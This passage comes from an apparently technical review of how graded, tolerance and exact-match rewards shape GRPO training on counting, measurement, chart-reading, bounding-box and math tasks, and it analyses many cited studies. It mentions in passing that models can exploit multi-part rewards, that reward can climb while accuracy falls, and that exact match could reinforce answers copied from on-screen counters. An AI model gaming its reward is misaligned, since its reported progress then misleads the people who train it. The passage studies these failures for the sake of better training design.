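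Nor would the guarantee rule out stalling. It concerns which policy is best, not how long training takes to find it. In the sheep example, 40 earns the highest reward with or without partial credit, and the model can still get stuck at 38. (When the model is unsure of the true count, partial credit can change the best answer as well.)

### How much less a near miss should earn

One remedy is to leave a clear gap between the reward for an exact answer and the reward for the best near miss. The growth formula shows how large the gap has to be. If the near miss starts with a probability of 0.30 and all other wrong answers earn nothing, the exact answer gains on the near miss only if the near miss earns less than this:

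| Starting probability of the exact answer | Limit on the near miss's reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.81 |
| 30% | 1.00 |

The stepped reward for counting parts on circuit boards gives 0.8 for a count that is off by one. This is just within the limit when the model is right 20% of the time, but far above the limit when it is right 1% of the time. A reward that is safe for one model can therefore be harmful for a weaker one, or for the same model on harder questions.

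When exact answers are already common, rewarding near misses carries little risk but also brings little benefit. *CADENCE* (2026) combines a correctness reward with partial credit for wrong answers that are numerically close. Over the first 100 steps of one experiment, about 49% of answers were correct, and about 12% of the wrong ones earned noticeable partial credit. Near misses therefore made up only 6% of all answers, far too few to outgrow the correct ones on average. Partial credit raised the share of answers that earned a reward only from 49% to 55%.

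### Success bonuses under GRPO

A composite reward creates the gap by adding a bonus for the exact answer. If the bonus makes up nine tenths of the reward, the answer 38 earns 0.07 instead of 0.7, which is close to the limit when the exact answer has a probability of 1%. But the formula for that limit leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The omission makes no difference in very large groups, where the division speeds up or slows down all answers to a prompt equally, but it matters a great deal in small groups. The next table shows how many times faster the score of 38 grows than the score of 40 in the original example.

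| Reward for 38 | Without the division | GRPO with groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (graded only) | 18 | 22 |
| 0.07 (nine tenths bonus) | 1.2 | 15 |
| 0 (exact match) | 38 shrinks | 38 shrinks |

In the 87% of groups that contain 38 but not 40, the division gives 38 the same advantage as a fully graded reward would. This makes composite rewards useful when every answer in a group is wrong, but it also preserves most of the graded reward's tendency to reinforce near misses.

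The bonus works better when most groups contain an exact answer, which may be why it helped so much in the geometry study. A problem that the model solves 37% of the time, the average for medium problems, yields at least one solution in 97.5% of groups of eight. When exact answers are rare, making the bonus effective requires either larger groups or dropping the division. An answer with a probability of 1% would appear in 62% of groups of 96, the size Shang and colleagues used, compared with 8% of groups of eight. Dropping the division restores the effect of the bonus at any group size, but weakens learning from groups in which every answer is wrong.

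### Narrowing the reward over time

A designer can also use partial credit early and withdraw it later. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning, then using partial credit if the reward stays at zero. If the model starts to exploit a reward with several parts, Verma recommends a reward tied to correctness. Shang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sun and others in which the model almost never gave a fully correct answer at the start. Training with partial credit and then an all-or-nothing reward gave better results than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

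The "Smooth Operator" experiment does this gradually by raising the steepness, but it doesn't show whether exact answers became more common. Under GRPO, even a very narrow reward can still favour near misses. If it gives 38 a slightly higher reward than other wrong answers, the division magnifies that difference in groups without a 40. The attraction disappears completely only if every near miss earns exactly zero or the difference is too small for the computer to register.

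The timing of the switch matters because exact match can only reinforce answers that the model still gives. If the graded phase reduced the probability of 40 from 1% to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain it, down from about 8%. If the graded phase raised it to 10%, 57% of groups will. The average reward rises in both cases, but the share of exact answers among the training samples shows which one is happening. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

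## Do graded rewards help models count objects in images?

In April 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that GRPO with a graded reward taught vision-language models to count better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did, while GRPO with a 0/1 reward did worse than SFT. Both comparisons use average error, and most of the graded reward's advantage over SFT comes from images of crowds. Two later studies that included a real exact-match reward found accuracy differences of less than two percentage points.

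### One counter, three kinds of training

Wang and colleagues drew their 3,803 training images from five existing datasets: 1,000 aerial photographs of sheep, 1,000 crowd scenes from a video game, 400 photographs of pedestrians, 1,000 of wheat heads and 403 of cars. The sheep photographs showed an average of 31 sheep, while the game scenes showed an average of 326 characters. The test set had 100 new images of each kind, plus 100 of manatees, which did not appear in training. The researchers trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL in three ways, using the same settings for both rewards. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) over all six kinds of image.

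| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.67 | 96.83 |
| SFT | 29.89 | 27.52 |
| GRPO, 0/1 reward | 32.44 | 38.81 |
| GRPO, graded reward | 25.16 | 24.07 |

The 0/1 reward here is the 50% tolerance reward, not exact match. Training on it still cut the larger model's error by 60%. The 0/1 reward levelled off in the second half of training, while the graded reward was still rising at the end. Levelling off is expected once most answers fall within such a wide margin.

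Wang and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with an exact-match reward. They also didn't report how often the model's counts were exactly right, so exact counts could have become more or less common as the error fell.

### Most of the gain comes from crowds

The overall MAE is a plain average over images, so the images with the largest counts dominate it. For the larger model, the graded reward's advantage over SFT breaks down like this:

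| Test images | MAE, SFT | MAE, 0/1 reward | MAE, graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 4.86 | 8.04 | 3.33 |
| Game characters | 97.41 | 145.55 | 88.10 |
| Pedestrians | 24.78 | 32.29 | 20.60 |
| Wheat heads | 18.51 | 22.68 | 14.52 |
| Cars | 11.63 | 14.42 | 9.71 |
| Manatees (not in training) | 7.93 | 9.88 | 8.16 |

Game characters account for 45% of the total gain over SFT, although their error fell by only 10%, the smallest relative improvement among the five familiar kinds. The error on sheep fell by 31% but barely affects the average. SFT was slightly better on manatees. With the smaller model, game characters and pedestrians together account for 99% of the gain, and the error on sheep is the same as with SFT.

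Sorting the familiar images by the number of objects makes the pattern clearer. Wang and colleagues do not list how many images fall in each range, but only one split fits their published averages:

| Objects in the image | Number of images | MAE, SFT | MAE, 0/1 reward | MAE, graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 84 | 2.65 | 3.43 | 2.43 |
| 21 to 50 | 176 | 7.39 | 11.87 | 6.95 |
| Over 50 | 240 | 59.15 | 83.00 | 50.83 |

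About 95% of the gain over SFT on these 500 images comes from images with more than 50 objects. For images with up to 20 objects, the graded reward lowered the larger model's error by 0.22 objects per image and raised the smaller model's by 0.07. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, since each result comes from a single training run.

### Predictions that bunch together

Wang and colleagues also found that the predictions of their best model, the larger one with the graded reward, varied less than the true counts, included far fewer very large values, and repeated certain numbers disproportionately often. On average, its answers were off by nearly a quarter of the true count.

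A model that is unsure of the count can learn to give a compromise answer under a graded reward, which would produce bunching. Rough estimation may also cause it. In one example from training, the model divides a crowded game scene into six regions and estimates each in round numbers (80, 20, 40, 30, 20 and 20). These add up to 210, but it answers 190. Wang and colleagues show the distribution of predictions for only this model, so it isn't clear whether the graded reward caused the bunching or SFT would have produced it too.

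### Changing the shape of the reward

Two studies from 2026 use more elaborate graded rewards, but neither compares them with exact match. Liu, Teng and colleagues, whose model counts only the objects that fit a description, replaced the straight-line reward with their Gaussian one and also required the model to give a range for the count before answering. The range earns credit only if it contains the true count, and earns more the closer both ends are to that count. If there are 19 people, the range 15 to 20 scores 0.68. The range score has a weight of 0.2, so this adds 0.14 to the reward.

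They trained on 2,000 pairs of an image and a description, whereas the SFT baseline used all 10,555 pairs in the training set. These are the results for the model with 3 billion parameters:

| Training | MAE, validation set | MAE, test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.24 | 9.67 |
| SFT, all data | 8.63 | 8.90 |
| GRPO, linear reward | 5.65 | 5.86 |
| GRPO, Gaussian reward | 5.68 | 5.62 |
| GRPO, Gaussian reward and range | 5.48 | 5.48 |

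All three versions of GRPO did far better than SFT while using about a fifth of the data. The shape of the reward made little difference. The Gaussian reward was slightly worse than the linear one on the validation set and slightly better on the test set. The range task reduced the error by another 0.14 to 0.20 objects.

Liu, Teng and colleagues also trained on the sheep, crowds and other images from the 2025 study. Their larger model reached an overall MAE of 14.4, compared with the published 24.07. About 72% of that improvement comes from the game characters, whose error fell from 88.10 to 46.15. They didn't test the parts of the method separately on these images, so the gain could come from the Gaussian, the range or other differences in training.

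They report exact accuracy only for a simpler test, in which the model had to say whether an image contained zero or one object of the described kind. It was right for 76.6% of 500 images, against 71.0% for the baseline. In three printed examples of real counting, the true counts are 19, 14 and 24. The model with the linear reward answers 17, 8 and 20, and the new model answers 19, 15 and 22. The new model is closer on all three but exactly right only on the first, which shows why MAE can't replace exact accuracy as a measure.

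The circuit-board study by Li, Hu and colleagues, from September 2026, has "Beyond Exact Match" in its title, but its ablation has no exact-match run. The ablation starts from a 27-billion-parameter model after SFT and compares GRPO with the full set of rewards against GRPO with a format reward alone, which checks only whether a reply has the right form. Li, Hu and colleagues nevertheless take the weak result of the format-only run as a sign that "sparse exact-match feedback provides limited supervision".

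| Training | Counting components | Counting pins | Type of defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 97.55 | 98.89 | 82.05 |
| GRPO, format reward only | 98.02 | 98.19 | 82.65 |
| GRPO, all rewards | 98.37 | 98.92 | 86.35 |

The counting scores were already close to 100 after SFT, so they had almost no room to rise. More than half of the small gain on components appeared with the format reward alone. The larger gains came on multiple-choice questions, such as identifying the type of defect, which don't use the stepped counting reward. Only 875 of the 10,393 training questions involved counting. The counting scores average exact accuracy with a rescaled MAE, so they don't show how many counts were exactly right.

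### Comparisons with a real exact-match reward

In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Object Counting in Vision-Language Models using Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Nair and Lei include an exact-match control and report exact accuracy. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 1,000 questions from TallyQA, a set of counting questions about photographs. Most of the training images contain fewer than ten of the objects being counted. The model must list each object's coordinates before giving the total, and several rewards score different parts of the reply.

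| Training | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.84% |
| SFT | 59.93% |
| GRPO, format only | 50.52% |
| GRPO, total matches the number of points listed | 65.51% |
| GRPO, exact match on the total | 65.51% |
| GRPO, graded by the number of points listed | 67.24% |
| GRPO, five rewards combined | 68.64% |
| GRPO, six rewards combined | 67.94% |

The graded reward here compares the number of listed points with the true count, so it scores the working rather than the final answer. It beat exact match by 1.73 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues report a test set of 100 questions, but a figure like 65.51% is impossible with that number. The percentages fit a test set of 287 to 290 questions, where 1.73 points is about five answers.

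A reward that checked only whether the total agreed with the model's own list of points, without using the correct count, led to the same accuracy as exact match. The identical figures may be a coincidence, but the format reward alone also raised accuracy by almost 16 percentage points. The untrained model rarely followed the required format, which made its counts hard to extract. Much of the improvement in this study therefore seems to come from getting the model to list objects and report the total properly, regardless of how the reward scores the number.

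Exact match also did fairly well given that Zeng and colleagues sampled only two answers per question. At the starting accuracy of about 35%, at most 46% of pairs would have one right and one wrong answer if the two answers are independent, so exact match provides no signal for more than half of the pairs.

*High-Resolution Visual Reasoning via Multi-Turn Grounding-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar comparison, again with a model that points to each object before counting. One reward checks only the final count, and the other adds partial credit for points that match the reference positions. Adding the partial credit raised one reported score from 81.0 to 81.9 and lowered the other from 35.0 to 34.9. The model learned to point accurately even without credit for the points, presumably because this helps it reach the right total.

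### Closer answers without more exact ones

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a graded reward on counting repeated movements in video, and exact accuracy and closeness to the true count moved in opposite directions. Their paper, *Your VLM is not good at counting pushups*, introduced PushupBench, a set of 446 exercise clips averaging 37 seconds. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking with a reward of 1 minus the relative error, with a minimum of 0.

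Besides exact accuracy and MAE, they report R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from always guessing the average count. R² is 1 for perfect counting, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

| Model | Exact accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 10 | 9.9% | −0.21 |
| Before training | 8.2% | −0.34 |
| After training on 968 clips | 5.9% | 0.23 |
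| After training on 391 selected clips | 14.5% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, for comparison | 42.1% | 0.82 |

The first round of training improved R² but lowered exact accuracy, from about 37 correct clips to 26. Some of the untrained model's correct answers were lucky, because people often exercise in sets of ten and the model tended to answer 10 whatever the video showed. A model that stops defaulting to 10 and starts to follow the movements can lose those lucky answers before it counts well enough to replace them, so the drop in accuracy doesn't mean that the model became worse at counting.

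The improvement to 14.5% came from better data, with no change to the reward. Li, Chen and colleagues removed every clip with a true count of 10, along with one source in which many movements were too fast for the sampled frames to capture. Mean absolute error fell from 8.9 before training to 5.7 afterwards. On another video benchmark, accuracy rose by 7.7 points for counting actions but fell by 17.6 points for counting objects.

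They also compared the linear reward with exact match and a stepped reward on the original 968 clips, which made exact match a true control. They conclude that the linear reward gave the highest R², even though the model at first collapsed towards answering 10. Always answering 10 earns an average of 0.651 under the linear reward and 0.106 under exact match. A perfect counter earns 1 under both, so learning to count perfectly adds 0.349 under the linear reward and 0.894 under exact match. R² measures how close the answers are, and the figures of 5.9% and 14.5% can't show which reward gives more exact answers because they come from different data.

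A low average error also doesn't guarantee a high rank on exact accuracy. In *ABACUS*, Mondal, Nag and Dutta (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with SFT and then with a reward that falls exponentially with relative error. On the validation images of FSC-147, an object-counting benchmark, the model had an MAE of 5.71, compared with 25.87 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CountQA, which gives credit only for exact answers, the model got 15.3% right and GPT-5.5 got 25.03%. The two benchmarks have different questions, so the difference in scoring is not the only possible reason for the reversal. The study also doesn't compare rewards, and much of the low error comes from splitting crowded images into smaller parts, without which the MAE was 10.87.

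### Small counts and crowds

When a count is small, being off by one is a failure. If a connector should have eight pins and one is missing, a model that answers 8 has overlooked the defect, although its relative error is only 14%. Models can also learn to get small counts exactly right. If a model is right half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers are all right or all wrong, so exact match nearly always gives a training signal. This weakens the main argument for partial credit, which showed no clear advantage in the experiments with pointing.

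Even small counts can be ambiguous. Zeng and colleagues found photographs in which annotators had marked several broccoli florets as one object, and Li, Chen and colleagues accept more than one count for 27 of their clips because it is unclear where a movement begins or ends. In such cases, accepting every defensible count makes more sense than giving partial credit to all near misses.

*CrowdCue* (Farazi, Ciftler and colleagues, 2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with SFT on four standard crowd-counting datasets, in which a single image can show up to 20,033 people. MAE was 9 for images with at most 50 people and 449 for those with more than 1,000. The latter make up 9% of the test images but account for 52% of the total error. Repeating the same training with a different random seed raised the overall MAE by 8.5%, from 81.64 to 88.61. By comparison, the graded reward's advantage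 over SFT in the 2025 study was 12.5%, on different images and from a single run of each method.

When a model counts a large crowd, an exact answer is mostly luck. Suppose its answers are spread evenly from 100 too low to 100 too high. The average error is then about 50, close to what Wang and colleagues found for images with more than 50 objects. Only one answer in 201 is exact, and 96% of groups of eight answers contain no exact one, so the model would learn very little from an exact-match reward. Someone planning an event also wouldn't care whether a crowd numbers 1,000 or 1,004. A reward based on relative error therefore fits both the model's ability and the purpose of the count.

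Exact match can even favour the wrong skill when the true count is too high for the model to get right by counting. In an early run by Li, Chen and colleagues, the model counted correctly in 31% of its attempts when the true number of repetitions was between 1 and 5. When the true number was between 16 and 20, every correct answer came from a reply that referred to a timer, a counter or other text on the screen, so an exact-match reward would have reinforced only those replies.

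When a dataset mixes small counts with crowds, the overall MAE barely reflects accuracy on the small counts. In the 2025 study, the larger model with the graded reward had an MAE of 27.25 on the 500 images of familiar kinds. Perfect counts on all 84 images with up to 20 objects would have lowered it only to 26.84.

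## Do graded rewards help models estimate distances, sizes and chart values?

A count has an exact answer that a model can reach, but the reference answer for a length or a distance is itself a measurement. Metric-Bench, Xi and colleagues' set of questions about rooms, takes its reference sizes from boxes around the objects in annotated 3D scans. One question asks for the size of the box around a pile of clothing on a couch, and a second annotation of the same pile could easily differ by several centimetres. Laser measurements can also be wrong. On one benchmark, most of the error of *Depth Pro 2* (2026), a model that estimates the depth of every pixel, comes from a few pixels around bare branches, where the laser reference gives the distance to the branch but the image shows sky.

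Even with a perfect reference, an exact match would be very rare. Some Metric-Bench values are given to the millimetre, such as a cup 0.126 m long. People who took the test had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 0.27 m. If their errors followed a bell curve of that width, about one answer in 670 would be right to the millimetre. On the same assumption, the untrained model in the study, with an RMSE of 0.74 m, would be right about once in 1,850 answers. If the model gave a group of 32 answers to each question, 98% of groups would contain no exact answer and give no signal under exact match. About a quarter of the model's answers would fall within 25 cm of the reference, so nearly every group would contain at least one answer that close.

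For measurements, the practical choice is between a tolerance reward and a graded one. A graded reward also gives different scores to answers within the margin, but some of those answers may differ by less than the error in the reference. If a table is 2.00 m long and the reference value is 2.05 m, a graded reward gives 2.05 a higher score than 2.00, while a reward with a tolerance of 25 cm gives both the same score.

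### Sizes and positions in rooms

Each Metric-Bench question shows a photograph of a room, gives the true measurements of several objects and asks for a measurement of another. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 5,000 such questions with GRPO, sampling 32 answers per question, and tested it on 1,340 questions from other rooms. Their reward is the sum of the exponential and stepped formulas described earlier. Mean relative accuracy (MRA) rose from 37.04 to 48.59 and RMSE fell from 0.74 m to 0.53 m. People scored 76.83 on a sample of 400 questions.

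MRA rose by about 21 points for depth (the distance from the camera) and by 11 to 12 points for sizes, positions and 3D boxes, but fell slightly for distances between two objects, from 21.14 to 19.81. When the question gave no measurements, MRA was still 47.56, so the model may have learned mainly how large furniture and rooms usually are.

Xi and colleagues also trained with each part of the reward separately. The last column gives the share of answers within a factor of 1.25 of the reference.

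| Reward used in training | MRA | RMSE | Within a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 37.04 | 0.739 m | 37.0% |
| Format only | 12.38 | 1.052 m | 8.6% |
| Format and exponential | 45.95 | 0.580 m | 42.8% |
| Format and stepped | 48.05 | 0.559 m | 45.4% |
| All three | 48.59 | 0.532 m | 47.1% |

The stepped reward works much like a 25 cm tolerance, since larger errors earn at most 0.05. These small rewards have a strong effect only when no answer in the group is within 25 cm, because GRPO's division then magnifies their differences. The stepped reward outperformed the purely graded one on all three measures, even RMSE, where a graded reward might be expected to do better. This may be because the graded reward's exponential curve is almost flat for large errors, which dominate the RMSE. An answer off by 4 m earns 0.02, and one off by 5 m earns 0.01.

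Adding the exponential to the stepped reward raised MRA by another half point. The exponential could help most with small objects, for which a 25 cm tolerance accepts almost any estimate, but the ablation results aren't broken down by object size.

Xi and colleagues also varied the number of intervals in the stepped reward and got an MRA of 48.59 with four, 46.14 with five, 48.88 with six and 47.69 with eight. These scores show no trend, and their spread of 2.7 points is larger than the 2.1-point gap between the exponential and stepped rewards. The ablation is therefore weak evidence that the stepped reward is better than the exponential one. It is stronger evidence that both improve on the starting model, since the exponential reward gained about 9 points and the stepped reward 11.

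Oddly, a format reward alone cut MRA to a third of its starting value here, whereas it raised accuracy by almost 16 points in Zeng and colleagues' counting study. Xi and colleagues conclude that an accuracy reward is crucial. The starting model is still a better baseline than the format-only model for judging how much the model learned from the numerical rewards.

### What the comparison with supervised fine-tuning measured

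Xi and colleagues also trained the same model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5. They compared the methods only on other benchmarks: RoboSpatial, which tests spatial understanding for robotics, and three general vision tests.

| Training | RoboSpatial | CountBench | V* Bench | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 91.7 | 61.8 | 58.6 |
| SFT | 40.9 | 90.9 | 63.4 | 51.3 |
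| SFT, then GRPO | 45.1 | 91.9 | 62.8 | 34.5 |
| GRPO | 55.1 | 92.0 | 68.6 | 81.8 |

SFT harmed performance on RoboSpatial and BLINK, while GRPO improved all four scores. This favours GRPO for anyone who wants to keep a model's other abilities. It doesn't show that GRPO gives better measurements than SFT, because the paper reports no SFT score on Metric-Bench. It also doesn't show that the graded reward made the difference, since a tolerance reward might preserve those abilities equally well.

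The GRPO model also did better on distances from a different source, Q-Spatial++. This dataset has 101 questions about photographs, and its creators physically measured the distances when they took the pictures. The model's RMSE fell from 144 cm before training to 65 cm after.

Wang and Ling (2025), in *SVQA-R1*, used the same benchmark but counted an answer as a success if it was within a factor of two of the truth, so anything between 1 m and 4 m passes for a distance of 2 m. Their graded reward is unusual in that it uses a language model to convert the answer and the reference into vectors and measures how similar the vectors are, for distances as well as descriptions. They report a success rate of 58%, more than 30% better than an SFT baseline. The method also trains on mirrored images, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The similarity score also isn't guaranteed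 to rate 2.1 m as closer to 2 m than 20 m is.

### Distances and sizes in videos

A more direct comparison with SFT comes from Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*. They generated more than 100,000 questions from 3D scans of rooms and trained two sizes of Qwen2-VL, sampling 14 answers per question. For numerical answers, they divide the absolute error by the smaller of the true and predicted values:

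$$\frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{\min(\hat{y},\, y)}$$

This number grows as the answer gets worse, so the training presumably reverses its sign. If the true distance is 2 m, answers of 1 m and 4 m both give an error of 1. Dividing by the smaller of the true and predicted distances removes ordinary relative error's bias towards low answers. But the penalty has no upper limit, so an answer of 10 cm gives an error of 19, enough to dominate its group.

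The test was VSI-Bench, Yang and colleagues' benchmark of indoor videos. These are the scores for its four numerical tasks and the average over all eight, for the model with 7 billion parameters:

| Task | No training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | 39.4 | 44.7 | 59.9 |
| Distance between objects | 25.0 | 27.6 | 29.6 |
| Object size | 25.8 | 46.1 | 50.8 |
| Room size | 43.2 | 50.4 | 48.3 |
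| Average of all eight tasks | 32.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

For the larger model, three quarters of GRPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes from counting. The lead averages only 1.5 points on the three measuring tasks, and SFT was better at estimating room sizes. For the smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, GRPO beat SFT by 5 to 10 points on each measuring task and by 24 points on counting. Liao and colleagues trained no version with a tolerance or exact-match reward, so the lead could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the graded reward.

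Distances improved least of the three measurements over the starting 7-billion-parameter model, at least under GRPO and SFT, even though they made up a large share of the data, with about 75,000 questions. The definition of distance may be part of the reason. Liao and colleagues calculated the training distances between the centres of objects, whereas a VSI-Bench question printed in their paper measures from the closest points. A long sofa and the table in front of it might be 1 m apart between centres but only 30 cm apart at their closest points. A graded reward then trains the model to get closer to the centre distance, which is the wrong quantity for such a question.

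Written reasoning didn't help these estimates. The smaller model averaged 35.4 when Liao and colleagues trained and tested it with direct answers, 31.2 when it first described what it saw, and 29.6 when it reasoned step by step.

Later projects often use rewards that are closer to the test's scoring metric. *EgoMind* (2026) uses MRA as the reward for numerical questions, and *SpatialLadder* (2025) uses a weighted form of relative accuracy. Jiao and colleagues still provide the clearest comparison on VSI-Bench. Their model trained with a graded reward alone scored 0.6 points below the one trained with a 0/1 reward, and it scored higher only when they added their other changes.

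### Reading values from charts

Reading a bar chart without number labels also involves measurement, since the reader has to compare a bar's height with the axis. Zhang, Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,453 such questions and accept any answer within 2% of the true value. They train the model first on 68,500 written examples of reasoning, then with GRPO on 3,400 questions, using the quadratic reward that reaches zero at an error of 2%.

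Their ablation removes stages of the training but never changes the reward:

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| SFT | 50.2% | 61.9% |
| GRPO | 56.6% | 64.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 60.1% | 66.0% |

GRPO alone did better than SFT alone while using a small fraction of the examples. But much of the gain over the untrained model disappears when the untrained model answers directly instead of reasoning first. In the main results, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model got 66.3% right when it answered directly and 60.7% when it had to reason first. The fully trained model got 67.1% with reasoning. That is about 20 more correct answers out of 2,453 than the untrained model got by answering directly, a difference that could be chance. The smaller model gained more, from 57.7% with direct answers to 61.3% after training.

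The natural control would be a 0/1 reward with the same 2% margin, since the benchmark scores answers that way. The two rewards can score correct answers differently. Suppose the true value is 50 and the model answers 50.1, 50.9, 52 and 55. Only the first two are within 2% of 50, so only they are correct on the benchmark.

| Sampled answer | Graded reward | Advantage, graded | Advantage, 2% tolerance |
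|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1 | 0.81 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 50.9 | 0.01 | −0.56 | 1 |
| 52 | 0 | −0.59 | −1 |
| 55 | 0 | −0.59 | −1 |

The graded reward makes 50.9 less likely, although the test would accept it. This pushes the model to read the chart more precisely, which may be worthwhile, but it could also slow improvement in the benchmark score.

The graded reward also adds little signal on hard questions, because answers outside the margin get no reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues addressed this by selecting which questions to use. They ran the model several times with different prompts and kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. A tolerance reward would also have given a signal on many of these. The researchers say they drew the questions from "the entire CRBench dataset", but the benchmark of that name has fewer than 3,400 questions, so the name must refer to a larger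 pool here. It is unclear whether that pool included test questions.

A relative margin suits charts poorly because it is stricter for short bars than for tall ones. On an axis from 0 to 100 that is 500 pixels tall, a 2% margin is 9 pixels for a bar with a value of 90, but for a bar with a value of 5 it is half a pixel, which is too fine to see. The error in reading a bar depends mainly on the scale of the axis, so a margin set as a share of the axis would be equally strict for tall and short bars.

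### Boxes around objects

Researchers have compared graded and 0/1 rewards more directly for bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark where objects are in an image. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a predicted box has the right size but is shifted sideways by a fifth of its width, its IoU is 0.67. A common 0/1 reward gives 1 for an IoU above 0.5, so this box earns as much as a perfect one. A graded reward can use the IoU itself.

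Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 7,000 examples to place boxes and points on objects that fit a description. A second model turns these into outlines, and the score is the average IoU of the outlines. *Dr. Seg* replaces an earlier system's 0/1 rewards with continuous rewards for box overlap and the distances between coordinates. Three of the tests resemble the training data, while in ReasonSeg the model has to infer which objects are meant.

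| Reward | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | ReasonSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 79.0 | 75.3 | 72.5 | 65.5 |
| Continuous | 80.0 | 76.3 | 74.0 | 64.7 |
| Continuous, converted to ranks | 80.1 | 76.6 | 73.9 | 65.5 |

The continuous reward gained 1.0 to 1.5 points on the familiar tests and lost 0.8 on ReasonSeg. Sun and colleagues attribute the loss to adding several scores with different spreads, because the score that varies most then dominates the update. To correct this, they replace each score with its rank among the scores from recent training steps. This makes almost no difference on the familiar tests and recovers the 0.8 points on ReasonSeg.

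The reported benefit from ranking is larger when the model must also mark the visual evidence it relies on. In that setting, the ReasonSeg score rises from 64.4 with the plain continuous reward to 67.8 with ranks. But changing only how many past scores the ranking uses moved that score between 63.3 and 67.8, so a difference of 0.8 means little. The gains on the three familiar tests are more convincing because ranking improved all three. They are also consistent with the measure, since average overlap increases as a box gets closer to the correct one, even if it is not perfect.

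A threshold can also do much worse than it did here. *OPERA* (2026), a system that finds described objects in videos, tried three IoU thresholds for its reward. Its quality score was 26.7 with a threshold of 0.3, 53.3 with 0.5 and 21.0 with 0.7. The lowest threshold accepted oversized boxes, so the reward reached about 0.75 while the outlines stayed poor. Early answers rarely passed the highest threshold, and the reward stayed flat for the first 1,500 steps. A designer therefore needs to test several margins for a tolerance reward, or several widths for a fixed-width graded reward, before concluding that the approach fails for measurements.

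### A case where a binary reward did better

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Perception via Anchored Description for Reasoning Segmentation*, report the opposite result, but their reward scores captions rather than numbers. Their model marks an object and writes a short caption for it. A separate model then measures the caption's similarity to the object and to the whole image. The binary reward is 1 if the caption is more similar to the object than to the whole image. One continuous version is the difference between the two similarities, and the other multiplies that difference by the caption's similarity to the object.

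On the ReasonSeg test set, the average overlap was 57.7 without a caption reward, 57.6 with the difference, 58.4 with the scaled version and 60.8 with the binary reward. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the continuous rewards to noise and shifts of scale in the scores. Noise is a plausible cause, since text-image similarity is only a rough guide to caption quality. This noise doesn't arise when a program compares two numbers, such as 2.1 m and 2 m.

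The size of the rewards is another possible cause. For the trained model, the two similarities average about 0.26 and 0.23, so their difference adds about 0.03 to the reward as the formulas are written. The binary reward adds 1, as do the format and location checks each. The experiment changed the caption reward's weight by a factor of about thirty as well as its shape, so it can't show that a binary shape is better.

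*REVEALER* (2025) made a similar comparison on a task with numerical answers and found the reverse. Its model rates, from 0 to 1, whether each element of a text prompt appears in a generated image. A reward based on the distance between the rating and the correct label gave 79.6% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for a 0/1 reward.

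## Do graded rewards help on text tasks with numerical answers?

For a length or a chart value, a closer answer is better. The same is true of text regression tasks, where the number is an estimate, such as predicting how much memory a program will use. But in a mathematics problem, the number is the last step of a chain of reasoning, and an answer can be close even though the method is wrong, as in the rounded multiplication described earlier.

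### Error size and the quality of reasoning

Suppose a farmer shears 48 sheep. A quarter of them give 3 kg of wool each and the rest give 4 kg each, so the total is 12 × 3 + 36 × 4 = 36 + 144 = 180 kg. One solution uses this method but has an error in the final addition and gives 280. Another multiplies 48 by 3.5, the plain average of 3 and 4, and gives 168. The table shows how GRPO scores these three answers as a group, with 1 minus the relative error as the graded reward.

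| Solution | Answer | Graded reward | Advantage, graded | Advantage, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 180 | 1 | 0.84 | 1.41 |
| Right method, slip at the end | 280 | 0.44 | −1.41 | −0.71 |
| Wrong method | 168 | 0.93 | 0.57 | −0.71 |

The graded reward makes the wrong method more likely and gives the largest penalty to the solution with a single slip. Exact match also gives no credit for the sound reasoning in that solution, but it doesn't reinforce the averaging mistake.

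A wrong answer that is close to the correct one sometimes comes from good reasoning. *CAPO* (2025) compares two wrong solutions to a mathematics problem. The first is based on a correct understanding of the problem but is off by one at the end, while the second uses an irrelevant strategy from the start. A graded reward would be higher for the first solution if the second answer happened to be further off, but the main difference is in the steps. *CAPO* therefore uses a language model to judge the reasoning.

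Verma, in *What Broke & Why*, warns that closeness in mathematics "can reward a wrong process that lands near the number", and recommends crediting individual steps only if the program or model that checks them is trustworthy. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) reports an early test in which a model judge gave partial credit for steps. Accuracy was 31%, compared with 34% for a reward based only on the final answer. Each reward was tested in a single run, so the results show little more than that step credit brought no obvious gain.

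### Small experiments on word problems

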